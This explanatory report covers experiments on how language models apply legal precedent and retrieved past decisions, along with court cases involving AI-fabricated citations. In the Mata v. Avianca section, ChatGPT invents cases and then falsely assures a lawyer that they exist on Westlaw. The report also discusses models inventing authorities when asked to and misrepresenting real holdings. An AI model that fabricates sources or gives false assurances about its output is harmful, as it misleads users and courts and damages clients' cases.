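The defendant's character made little difference to the students or to GPT-4o, but the judges upheld the conviction 93% of the time when the defendant was unsympathetic and 56% of the time when the defendant was sympathetic. The judges also upheld the conviction more often when the precedent favored reversing it (86%) than when the precedent favored upholding it (65%), which is hard to explain on any theory of judging.

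Posner and Saran are generous in concluding that GPT-4o applies precedent correctly. GPT-4o still upheld the conviction in 76% of runs when given the precedent for reversing, compared with 98% when given the precedent for upholding. This 22-point difference is smaller than the students' 32-point difference. Most real appeals fail, and Posner and Saran suggest that this may have biased GPT-4o toward upholding.

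The judges' figures come from very few people. Only about ten judges saw the sympathetic defendant together with the precedent for upholding, and four of them upheld. That combination accounts for most of the gap between the judges and GPT-4o. The 100 GPT-4o runs are also repeated samples from one model, and when Posner and Saran repeated them later with the same settings, 24 decisions changed.

They then tested newer models, some of which could read the documents in full. In twelve of fourteen repeat experiments, the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. The other two experiments used GPT-4.1 at different settings. Gemini 3 Pro was closer to the students but still differed from them by 33 points on average, and from the judges by 58 to 60. A model that followed the precedent in every run would differ from the students by about 35 points and from the judges by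 about 58, so Gemini 3 Pro probably followed it nearly every time, much more strictly than any group of people in the experiment.

### Citing a precedent without following it

Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. In one attempt, they told it that real judges often consider how sympathetic a defendant is. With this instruction, sympathy had no significant effect on its decisions, and the effect of the precedent disappeared. GPT-4o still referred to precedent in 89% of its explanations, so anyone who read only those would have thought that the precedent was deciding the case.

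In another attempt, Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to predict how many of 25 judges would uphold the conviction. It predicted 18 in three of the four versions and 17 in the other, so the precedent and the defendant made little difference. When they cast GPT-4o as a legal scholar evaluating the trial court's ruling, the precedent mattered more than in the original experiment, and sympathy for the defendant began to matter too. They describe this as more like the human judges. However, they also report that GPT-4o agreed more often with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, while the judges had tended to favor that defendant.

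Telling GPT-4o to follow a particular judicial philosophy did not change its decision either. Posner and Saran gave it *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, a 1949 article by Lon Fuller in which five fictional judges disagree about trapped cave explorers who killed and ate a companion. GPT-4o predicted that two of the judges would uphold the sympathetic defendant's conviction, two would reverse it and one would not decide. When Posner and Saran told it to apply each philosophy itself, it upheld the conviction every time. When told to decide as a legal realist, it gave policy reasons for the result that the precedent supported.

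Newer models can, to some extent, use a judge's philosophy to predict that judge's decisions. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used models to profile Supreme Court justices from their past opinions on fourteen dimensions, such as natural law against legal positivism. They then asked ten models how an unnamed justice with a given profile would answer the main question in a case. Without a profile the score is 50% by design, because every case appears once from the majority's side and once from the dissent's. With a profile, the models averaged 61.7%, ranging from 51.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 71.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. GPT-4o could also forecast how Fuller's judges would disagree, so a good forecast is no evidence that a model would decide differently itself.

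### Which state's law governs a car accident?

A war-crimes appeal is far from a judge's ordinary work, so in *Silicon Formalism* the same two researchers repeated an experiment that Klerman and Spamann had run with 61 federal judges. It concerned a car accident in which a passenger was severely injured while her friend was driving. A court had valued her pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Under Nebraska law she would recover all of it, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000. The judge had to choose which state's law applied.

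Which state's law applies depends on where the court sits. Wyoming courts apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which Klerman and Spamann took to mean the state where both people lived at the time. They varied the court, the location of the accident and which of the two people was more sympathetic. The two people always lived in the same state, and the accident always happened in the other.

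In all 200 runs, GPT-5 chose the law the designers considered correct, while the judges did so in 32 of 61 cases (52%).

| Court | Both people lived in | Accident in | Correct law, according to the designers | Judges who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska (no cap) | 7 of 8 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas (cap) | 3 of 5 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska (no cap) | 16 of 25 |
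| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas (cap) | 6 of 23 |

The judges applied the cap in 9 of the 28 cases that called for it (32%) and in 10 of the 33 that did not (30%). The law therefore made almost no difference to their choice, and neither did sympathy. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges thought it unjust to cut a badly injured woman's damages by two thirds. Both Wyoming judges who avoided the cap relied on a public policy exception. Of the 17 South Dakota judges who chose Nebraska law when both people had lived in Kansas, nine mistakenly considered where the people lived after the accident.

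The contrast between 100% and 52% overstates how far the judges departed from the law. The South Dakota test lists several considerations, including where the injury occurred, where the careless driving occurred and where the relationship was centred. Posner and Saran doubt that the test has only one permissible answer. One judge counted the Kansas contacts (the rental, the hospital and the accident) and concluded that a shared home in Nebraska was trivial by comparison. If that is a permissible reading, GPT-5 treated an open-ended standard as a fixed rule, and its perfect score in South Dakota shows consistency more than correctness. Wyoming's rule is clear, and 10 of 13 judges followed it.

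Among the other models, Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92%, GPT-4o 90%, o4-mini 79% and Llama 4 Maverick 75%. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 scored 50%, slightly worse than the judges. GPT-4.1 was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case because it always applied the law of the state where both people lived. Most states have abandoned Wyoming's rule, so these errors are consistent with Doyle and Tucker's suggestion that the majority rule may interfere with a minority rule in a model's instructions.

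GPT-4o's mistakes include a clear misuse of precedent. Depending on the version, either the driver's or the passenger's lawyer cited *Peters v. Peters*. In that case, a Hawaii court applied Hawaii law to an accident involving a New York couple, partly because they had bought insurance from a Hawaii car-rental agency. GPT-4o mentioned *Peters* in 6 of its 21 wrong decisions, and in one it argued that buying insurance in Nebraska suggested reliance on Nebraska's laws. South Dakota's own supreme court had twice applied the law of the state the parties shared, and those decisions should have counted for far more than one from Hawaii. None of the 17 judges who reached the same wrong result cited *Peters*. GPT-5 mentioned it in at least one opinion and correctly distinguished it.

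The experiment also shows that a model may apply whatever law is in its file. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's cap in 2019, after Klerman and Spamann had run their study. When Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the original documents and asked whether Kansas had a cap, it said yes each time. That was the right answer for the experiment, but a lawyer whose file left out the 2019 decision would have received a consistent, well-written opinion applying outdated law.

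### Is strict rule-following good judging?

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, found even stricter rule-following across six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, on short cases in which following the rule conflicts with doing justice. People weighed the two against each other. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to do justice. Providing precedents or requiring reasons affected people's decisions but had little effect on the models' decisions.

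This seems to contradict the war-crimes appeal, where the precedent did change GPT-4o's decisions. One possible explanation is that the tribunal's statute did not settle whether the prosecution had to prove specific direction, so *Šainović* or *Vasiljević* supplied a rule that the file lacked. If a case already states a clear rule, a precedent that applies it adds nothing for a strict follower of rules. But a precedent that makes an exception to the rule should matter, and a model that ignored it would be making a serious mistake.

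Formalism means deciding cases by legal rules alone. Its defenders want judges to leave lawmaking to legislatures and to treat like cases alike, whoever the parties are. Posner and Saran give New York bail decisions as an example in its favor. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court, but many also considered how serious the crime was. A 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues found that a program predicting the risk of not returning could cut jailing by 41.9% without increasing crime.

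Legal realists hold that judges do, and sometimes should, respond to morality and consequences as well as rules. Rules are incomplete, and applying them strictly can produce results that nobody wanted. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down damage caps, for example, so the judges who avoided the Kansas cap shared a view that many higher courts have endorsed. But the experiment put them in the position of a trial judge, who cannot overrule another court. A trial judge who thinks the cap unjust can distinguish the cases that apply it or rely on a recognized exception, as the two Wyoming judges did, and a higher court can then review that reasoning.

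None of the judges in the war-crimes appeal mentioned sympathy, although it affected their decisions. Posner and Saran point out that a model trained to imitate such judges perfectly would decide on grounds it never disclosed and write a formal legal opinion to justify the result. They doubt that any democracy would accept this. They attribute the models' formalism to training text that contains mostly the "official story" of judging, in which judges apply the law and have little discretion.

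Posner's main argument that the models' formalism is a defect relies on their resemblance to law students. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked in an April 2026 lecture, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. The argument is weak. Students would make poor judges because they lack experience with evidence, procedure and people, but that doesn't make their closer attention to precedent a fault. Three of the 31 judges also wrote reasons that contradicted their own decisions. They had only an hour, which suggests that haste explains part of the difference. The resemblance also doesn't hold for every model, since Gemini 3 Pro probably followed the precedent more strictly than the students did.

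Posner's better objection concerns accountability. People can argue with a human judge, appeal the decision and later appoint different judges. Posner said of a case that could go either way, "I want a human to flip the coin so ..."

### Refund requests with the outcomes switched

A judge's opinion gives reasons as well as a result, but businesses that handle refunds or insurance claims may record only the facts of each request and whether they approved it. Software can retrieve the most similar past requests and show them to a language model along with the written policy. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the facts and the recorded outcomes separately to find out which affects the model's decision.

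They paraphrased nine public policies, including Airbnb's, eBay's, Apple's warranty and the IRS's rules for waiving penalties, into five or six numbered criteria each. They wrote 310 requests and kept the 65 that their main model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, approved in some but not all of four attempts. For each of these, they wrote six near-copies with a few details changed, so that three clearly deserved approval under the policy and three clearly did not.

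In one request, an Airbnb guest finds that the hot water runs out after about ten minutes of showering and reports it on the first day with a video. The policy covers advertised amenities that do not work, but not minor inconveniences, so the guest could win or lose. In the near-copies where the guest's claim is stronger, the host cancels the day before arrival, the apartment has no hot water for the whole winter stay, or it has no running water at all. In those where the claim is weaker, the shower head sprays slightly to one side, the guests used up the hot water by leaving a tap running for an hour, or they complain three weeks after leaving and have no evidence.

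DeepSeek approved this request in three of six attempts when it was given no past cases. It never approved the request when the three weaker cases were marked as denied, and it approved every time when they were marked as approved.

The table shows DeepSeek's approval rates across all 65 requests, each based on 390 decisions. "Stronger" and "weaker" compare the past cases with the new request from the customer's point of view. Without any past cases, DeepSeek approved 51.5% of the time.

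| Recorded outcome | Past cases weaker than the request | Past cases stronger than the request |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 76.7% | 40.0% |
| None shown | 58.5% | 34.6% |
| Denied | 32.1% | 6.4% |

Changing the outcome shown for the past cases from denied to approved raised the approval rate by 44.6 points with the weaker cases and by 33.6 with the stronger ones. Yao and colleagues call the average, 39.1 points, the label effect, and it was positive under all nine policies. When no outcome was shown, stronger past cases led to fewer approvals than weaker ones, a difference of about 24 points that they call the facts contrast.

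The two effects nearly cancel when the record is accurate, meaning that past cases are marked as the policies require. DeepSeek approved 40.0% of new requests after seeing stronger cases marked as approved, and 32.1% after seeing weaker cases marked as denied. Without past cases it approved 51.5%, so accurate records of either kind lowered its approval rate.

### What binding precedents would require

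In a court, past cases might bind the decision maker. Under *a fortiori* constraint, the new customer must win if a customer with a weaker request than theirs won, and must lose if one with a stronger request lost. The outcome remains open if the stronger request won or the weaker one lost.

| Past cases | Binding precedent would require | DeepSeek approved |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker than the request, approved | Approval | 76.7% |
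| Stronger than the request, approved | Neither | 40.0% |
| Weaker than the request, denied | Neither | 32.1% |
| Stronger than the request, denied | Denial | 6.4% |

DeepSeek's figures are in the order that *a fortiori* constraint would produce, with the two open combinations close together in the middle. A model that merely copied outcomes would have approved everything in the top two rows and nothing in the bottom two. DeepSeek came close to denying every request when stronger ones had lost, as required, but it also denied nearly a quarter of the requests that a bound court would have had to approve.

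This does not mean that DeepSeek reasoned *a fortiori*. A past case without an outcome cannot bind anyone, yet such cases also moved DeepSeek's decisions by 24 points. Two separate effects, a pull toward the recorded outcome and a pull away from the facts, would produce nearly the same four figures. Adding their averages predicts each figure to within three points.

The comparison also assumes that every past case is clearly stronger or weaker than the new one, which is only roughly true. A misaligned shower head and a limited supply of hot water are different complaints, and under Horty's account they could not be ranked without judging how serious each is. Yao and colleagues wrote a second set of past cases that change only the criterion that makes the request a close call, which suits the comparison better. With these, DeepSeek's label effect was larger, at 51.9 points.

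### Larger models ignored the outcomes but not the facts

Yao and colleagues gave the same requests to three Claude and three GPT models. The table shows both effects in percentage points. The first figure in each column is for the original past cases, and the second is for the cases that differ only on the disputed criterion. An asterisk marks a figure the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

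| Model | Label effect | Facts contrast |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 / +51.9 | −23.8 / −12.1* |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 / +31.3 | −22.1 / −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 / +23.1 | −27.2 / −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4* / −3.6* | −19.0 / −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 / +36.4 | −19.5 / −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8* / +2.3* | −12.8 / −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1* / −7.9 | −27.2 / −41.0 |

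The largest Claude and GPT models, Opus and Sol, showed no positive label effect, and with one set of past cases Sol moved slightly away from the recorded outcomes. An average near zero can hide changes in both directions. With the second set of cases, "approved" labels raised Opus's approval rate for 11 requests and lowered it for 20.

Disregarding the past outcomes is mostly correct for this task. The instructions told the models to decide "by applying the written criteria to the verified facts", and the two combinations in which precedent would bind are the ones with wrongly recorded outcomes, which a later clerk should not repeat. A court, however, must follow a binding precedent even if it was wrong. The experiment does not show whether Opus or Sol would do so if the instructions gave past decisions that authority.

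All six Claude and GPT models, including Opus and Sol, were less likely to approve a request shown next to stronger unlabelled cases than next to weaker ones. Yao and colleagues suggest that a model may notice what the stronger cases have and the new request lacks, and treat the difference as decisive even if it isn't under the policy. Or the stronger cases may raise the standard, as an ordinary candidate looks worse after three excellent ones. Sampled reasons from the Airbnb request fit either explanation. DeepSeek called ten minutes of hot water "a minor inconvenience" when the other cases involved guests with no water at all, but treated it as an amenity that did not work when the other complaints were weaker.

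If the first explanation is right, the model is distinguishing cases incorrectly, because a real difference from a winning case counts against the new request only if the policy makes that difference matter. The result also suggests that a lawyer who fills a model's input with the most dramatic wins may make an ordinary but sound claim look weak, although no experiment has tested this with judgments.

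Past cases sometimes made the best models less accurate. Three people who had not written the materials judged 40 of the requests from the policies alone, and agreed on whether to approve or deny 39 of them. GPT-6.1 Sol matched their answers in 94.9% of decisions without past cases, and did worse with every kind of unlabelled case. When a keyword search supplied the three most similar cases with correct outcomes, agreement with the human answers fell by 19.7 points for Opus and 15.4 for Sol. Switching those outcomes to wrong ones raised Opus's agreement by 12 points. Retrieval gives a model real cases to cite, but it can also lead the model to misapply a rule it would have applied correctly without them.

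### Can an instruction remove the effect?

Yao and colleagues tried two warnings on DeepSeek. Telling it that past decisions "may have been recorded wrongly" and that the written criteria decide the outcome reduced the label effect from 39.0 to 21.8 points. Telling it not to rely on recorded decisions at all reduced the effect only to 29.1 points. In a separate experiment with six fictional organizations, letting DeepSeek reason before answering reduced the effect from 55.1 to 37.5 points.

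The similarity of the past cases mattered more than the warnings. When Yao and colleagues replaced a request's near-copies with those of a different request under the same policy, the label effect fell from 39.6 points to 6.3, which they could not distinguish from zero. This is sensible, because a past outcome should carry less weight when the cases are less alike. The facts contrast fell less, from about 30 points to 17, so even loosely related cases changed how DeepSeek assessed the new request.

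Mistakes in a record can therefore spread to new decisions. When Yao and colleagues reversed every stored outcome and the keyword search chose the cases, DeepSeek's decisions moved 24.9 points toward the wrong outcomes. The shift was still 15.6 points after the researchers removed near-copies of the request from the store. Neither Opus nor Sol showed a detectable shift toward the wrong outcomes.

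### How far this carries over to courts

The evidence comes from consumer policies and short fact sheets. A past refund decision has no reasoning, no dissent and no court above it, so the refund experiment does not test whether a model can find a holding or give more weight to a higher court. Yao and colleagues wrote most of the materials with the help of an AI assistant. Real archives are also unlikely to contain three near-copies of every new request.

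Choosing close calls probably made the effects larger than they would be for ordinary requests, most of which a written policy settles. The researchers identified close calls by DeepSeek's behavior, but in 34 further attempts without past cases, only 24 of the 65 requests remained between 25% and 75% approval. DeepSeek's label effect was about as large on the other 41. Sol agreed closely with the human answers, which shows that requests DeepSeek answered inconsistently were often easy for a stronger model. The human answers are also uncertain, because the policy did not directly decide 35 of the 40 requests.

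The written rules outranked past decisions in every version. In the war-crimes appeal, the precedent gave a reasoned holding on a question the statute left open, and the models responded to it. The past refund decisions came without reasons, under a policy that already stated the criteria, and the largest models disregarded them. Common-law courts often face a situation between these two, with several past outcomes, partial reasons and no written rule that outranks them.

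## From Mata v. Avianca to suspension: fabricated and misrepresented cases in court

In the appeal and refund experiments, researchers chose the past cases and gave them to the model. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to find supporting cases does not have that safeguard. Since 2023, courts in dozens of countries have dealt with filings that cite invented decisions or misrepresent real ones. Invented cases get most of the attention, but misrepresented ones are harder to catch and matter more for reasoning by analogy.

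### A knee injury and six invented opinions

Roberto Mata alleged that a serving cart struck his knee on an Avianca flight from El Salvador to New York. The airline asked a federal court to dismiss his lawsuit, arguing that he had missed the two-year limit for suing under the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers answered that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year period.

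Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had about thirty years' experience, all in state courts, and his firm's database subscription gave him little access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that a defendant's bankruptcy pauses the time limit. It produced a general discussion that reached this conclusion but cited no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT generated summaries and excerpts of decisions that did not exist.

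Advocates usually start from the conclusion their client needs, but a search of real cases can come back empty, which warns them that the argument may lack support. ChatGPT's opening discussion, which came before any invented cases, also wrongly treated the answer as depending on the law of the country where the passenger sues. Courts have generally held that the Convention aims at one uniform time limit. An argument by analogy would have had to address that purpose, because it counts against letting one country's bankruptcy law extend the limit.

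Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief and filed it on March 1, 2023, without reading any of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of them, and that the few they found did not support Mata's argument. Neither of Mata's lawyers withdrew the brief. Castel looked for the cases himself, could not find several, and in April ordered LoDuca to produce them. LoDuca obtained extra time by falsely claiming to be on vacation, then filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written.

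The longest-lived of these invented cases is *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. It begins as a claim over one man's death, then switches to a different man, whom the airline had refused to let board an overbooked flight. Its docket number belongs to another case, and one of its three judges sits on a different court. Another excerpt, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as precedent. Schwartz had searched for *Varghese* and could not find it. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it replied that it was and that he could read it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial legal databases.

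Schwartz admitted on May 25 that ChatGPT had made up the cases, after Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be punished. On June 22, Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly and ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge named as an author of a fake opinion. He found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, and wrote that the record would look quite different if they had told the truth soon after Avianca's challenge.

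The brief also misused real cases. Castel noted in a footnote that, of the real decisions the lawyers cited, only one supported the point they cited it for, and one more did so in part.

### Why the inventions looked right

A language model without a database writes a citation as it writes everything else, by predicting what is likely to come next. American citations follow a rigid pattern. The one for *Varghese*, "925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)", refers to page 1339 in volume 925 of the *Federal Reporter*'s third series, and to a 2019 decision of the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia. From the huge number of citations in its training text, the model learns what belongs in each position, and which courts and parties tend to go with which disputes. But the exact numbers for an ordinary case may appear only a few times, often too few for the model to reproduce them. When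 it can't, it fills each position with something typical. The volume and page given for *Varghese* belong to *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of another court.

Models are less likely to get famous cases wrong because so many writers cite them. The risk is higher on obscure points, where lawyers most want help, and when the request assumes that a suitable case exists. Schwartz asked for federal decisions in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. If there were none, ChatGPT could comply only by making them up. The models in the abstention tests also tended to comply when they should have declined.

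### What retrieval fixes

Retrieval addresses the cause of fabricated citations, because a model that cites only the fetched judgments can copy the names and numbers from them. But the search may return the wrong judgment or one that is no longer good law, and the model may misdescribe the right judgment or add something from memory.

Varun Magesh and colleagues tested legal research products with built-in retrieval in 2024 and found that the products hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, according to the published article as cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it, so the range covers much more than invented cases. The products they tested are now more than two years old.

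Errors from such products still reach the courts. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a Westlaw product. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted companies. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, describes the ruling in a guide for law firms.

In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested eight generations of ChatGPT models that the public can use for free. They gave each model about 100 legal drafting tasks and checked the more than 8,000 resulting citations against Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database of court records. The early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but the improvement did not last, and GPT-5.1 hallucinated 6.57% of its citations. If errors were independent, a brief with ten citations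 would have about an even chance of containing at least one hallucinated citation. Errors probably cluster in difficult briefs, which would make the share of affected briefs smaller.

OpenAI has replaced GPT-5.1 several times since, so the exact figure is out of date. The newer models in the test also cited more cases per document, and less familiar ones, so a lawyer had more to check even where the error rate was no higher. The strongest current models make subtler mistakes. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a test by the legal AI company Harvey in which these models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that a court had set aside.

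### What the Charlotin database counts

Most public figures on the problem come from a single list. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting decisions about AI-generated errors in April 2025 because he could find little data on how often they happened. The list has grown quickly:

| Date | Decisions listed |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | about 712 |
| Late April 2026 | 1,352 |
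| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 |
| November 23, 2026 | 2,334 |

The last figure comes from Robert's (2026) interview with Charlotin in the *ABA Journal*, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Although the total is still growing, the number of new cases per quarter fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, and Charlotin had logged only 117 in the first weeks of the fourth quarter. He attributes most of the decline to better models and tools.

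The decline may be partly due to how Charlotin collects the cases. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves about 940 decisions from before 2026, but his list contained only about 712 in December 2025. He must therefore have found more than 200 of the older decisions later, and he will probably find more from the latest quarters too. Courts also take months to rule on a filing, so a fall in decisions lags behind any fall in errors.

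Each entry in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a court decision, not a citation or a sanction. He includes a decision if the court discussed the use of AI in more than a passing remark and found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. He also includes some decisions in which a party's use of AI was alleged but not confirmed, which he calls a judgment call. Many entries record only a warning. Vaquill's staff found 1,492 entries from the United States in the October data. In 885 of these, the person responsible had no lawyer, and 587 involved a lawyer. Among the entries involving a lawyer, 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 recorded a sum of money, with a median of $3,000.

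Totals differ between lists. In early June 2026, UNC Law Library found 1,058 American cases in Charlotin's database, 889 with a warning label on Lexis and 797 with one on Westlaw. In the United Kingdom, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October.

These lists cannot give an error rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants write with AI, how many citations those filings contain, or how many false ones went unnoticed. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. No comparable audit of court filings exists. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026), researchers at Stanford have analyzed 127,518 civil complaints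 from four county courts. Even a reliable estimate of how many were written with AI would not show whether the law in them was right.

The entries can't be used to rank the models either. Of the 587 that involve American lawyers, only 117 name a tool. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model and 14 mention Claude, which may reflect little more than how many people use each. Between 30 and 40 name a product sold specifically to lawyers. Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. UNC Law Library's article is less reassuring, because it points out that the lists include only people who were caught and then mentioned by a court.

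### Heavier penalties

The typical penalty is still modest, but the most severe ones now far exceed $5,000. The largest sum against American lawyers in the October data is $110,204.38, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon. After the fake cases in their filings were discovered, the lawyers deleted them but kept the statements of law that the cases were supposed to prove, which the judge called a coverup.

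Some courts have ended cases over false citations. In March 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, struck out the opening brief in *Grant v. City of Long Beach* and dismissed the appeal. A Missouri court dismissed an appeal in *Kruse v. Karlen* and ordered the appellant, who had cited numerous fictitious cases, to pay the other side $10,000. In February 2026, Judge Katherine Polk Failla of the federal court in Manhattan went further in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* and entered a default judgment against a party whose lawyer had repeatedly filed false citations. This kind of sanction falls on the client, who may have had a good case and not known how the lawyer did the research.

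Other courts have suspended lawyers. In June 2026, in *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit fined the lawyers $2,500 each and barred them from practising before it for six months. On November 24, 2026, the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer. Her brief in a lawsuit against the city cited four cases that did not exist, attributed quotations to opinions that did not contain them, and misrepresented seven other cases. When a federal judge asked for copies of the four nonexistent cases, Wilson sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them, then brought three other cases to the hearing, and admitted using AI only when the judge asked, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

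The Ohio suspension doesn't show what penalty a fake citation alone would bring. The bar association's complaint covered five clients, and one couple had won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against Wilson over a roofing dispute that had nothing to do with AI.

Courts tend to punish a lawyer's response to the mistake more than the mistake itself. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. In Colorado, a lawyer noticed his fake citations before a hearing, did not alert the court and then blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days. The Justice Department's internal investigators found that a federal prosecutor had blamed fabricated quotations on a draft filed by mistake, without disclosing that they came from AI.

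### Judges who withdrew their own opinions

Judges make the same mistakes. In July 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out errors. A lawyer in a New Jersey securities case wrote to Judge Julien Neals that his opinion misstated the outcomes of three cited cases and attributed quotations to decisions that did not contain them. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate replaced an order that named people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October, Neals explained that an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both judges' offices had released the rulings before doing their usual checks.

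Fabricated and misrepresented cases are more serious in a judge's opinion than in a lawyer's brief, because no opponent answers the opinion before it takes effect and other courts may cite it. Judges also sign orders that the winning side has drafted. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge signed such an order, which relied on two nonexistent cases, and the state's Court of Appeals set it aside in 2025.

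An invented case can spread through the ruling that exposes it. Castel attached the text of *Varghese*, marked as fake, to his order. Westlaw and Lexis both copied the text into their databases, where its citations linked to other fake cases, and removed it a few days later. UNC Law Library found that only one other court has cited *Varghese* since, to describe the danger of such cases.

### Real cases with invented holdings

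Charlotin sorts errors into three main kinds: fabricated authorities, which do not exist; false quotations, which are wrongly attributed to real sources; and misrepresented authorities, which are real but do not support the point for which the party cites them. In *Mata*, he records ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. In *Grant*, he records two fabricated cases and thirteen misrepresented ones, including decisions that the lawyer cited on the removal of children from their parents, though they had nothing to do with it.

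*Grant* is an extreme example, but misrepresentation is common. In May 2026, Charlotin's database listed 30 decisions dated between March 22 and October 30, 2024. Nine entries described the error only in free text. Of the other 21, 17 included a fabricated authority and 11 included a misrepresented one. Those 21 entries recorded 34 invented cases and 29 real cases that a party had misrepresented. The numbers are rough, since one entry records a single invented case although its summary mentions several, and *Grant* alone accounts for 13 of the 29. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) covers a longer period, to mid-December 2025, and also found that fabricated citations were the most common type of error, with misrepresented precedents among the other frequent types.

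Misrepresentation is probably much more common than any of these counts suggest. Of the 11 entries that included it, eight also included something fabricated. Two of the other three concerned material offered as evidence, a conversation with ChatGPT in one and a list of cars in the other, rather than misdescribed cases in a brief. The third, *Thomas v. Commissioner*, is the only entry in which a court objected to a brief solely because real cases did not match the points they supported, and even that brief had stated the law correctly. The most likely explanation is that an invented case prompts a judge to read the other citations closely, and nothing does so when every case in the brief exists.

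Checking that the cited cases existed would not have caught the errors in a motion before the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025). A party to *An v. Archblock* wanted an order forcing the other side to hand over documents. The motion relied on a real decision, but that decision was about whether the court had authority over a defendant, not about exchanging documents. The motion also attributed to another real decision, *Deutsch v. ZST Digital Networks*, a sentence about how a party cannot unilaterally decide to stay discovery. That sentence is not in *Deutsch*, which is about an arrest warrant, and the judge could not find it in any case.

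In *Leiske v. Kidd*, also in Delaware, a lawyer learned in January 2026 that his brief contained fabricated quotations. The correction he filed the next day removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. This turned false quotations into misrepresentations, which are harder to spot because a reader can search for a quotation but has to read the judgment to assess a paraphrase.

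False analogies are harder to detect than fabricated or misrepresented cases. In a Dutch tax dispute over which cars were comparable to a Ferrari 812 Superfast, the taxpayer offered ten that ChatGPT had picked for their similar economic context and competitive position. The cars were real and may have been described accurately, but the court held that comparability depends on how an average consumer sees the cars, so the shared features were the wrong ones. A model can make the same mistake with a precedent that it has named and described correctly.

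### Rules that require checking

American lawyers already had a duty to check their filings. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the filing. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five lawyers for one company had violated the rule by signing documents with fabricated and misrepresented authority that nobody had checked.

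Courts disagree on whether to add rules about AI. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring lawyers to certify how they had used AI and decided against it, while the Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification requirement on the firm in *Lnu*. In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court began to require lawyers and litigants to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". It is debatable whether a case is "accurately cited" if its name and page are right but its holding is misstated. A narrow reading would cover fabricated cases but not misrepresented ones. The rule would be more useful if it also required somebody to have read each case.

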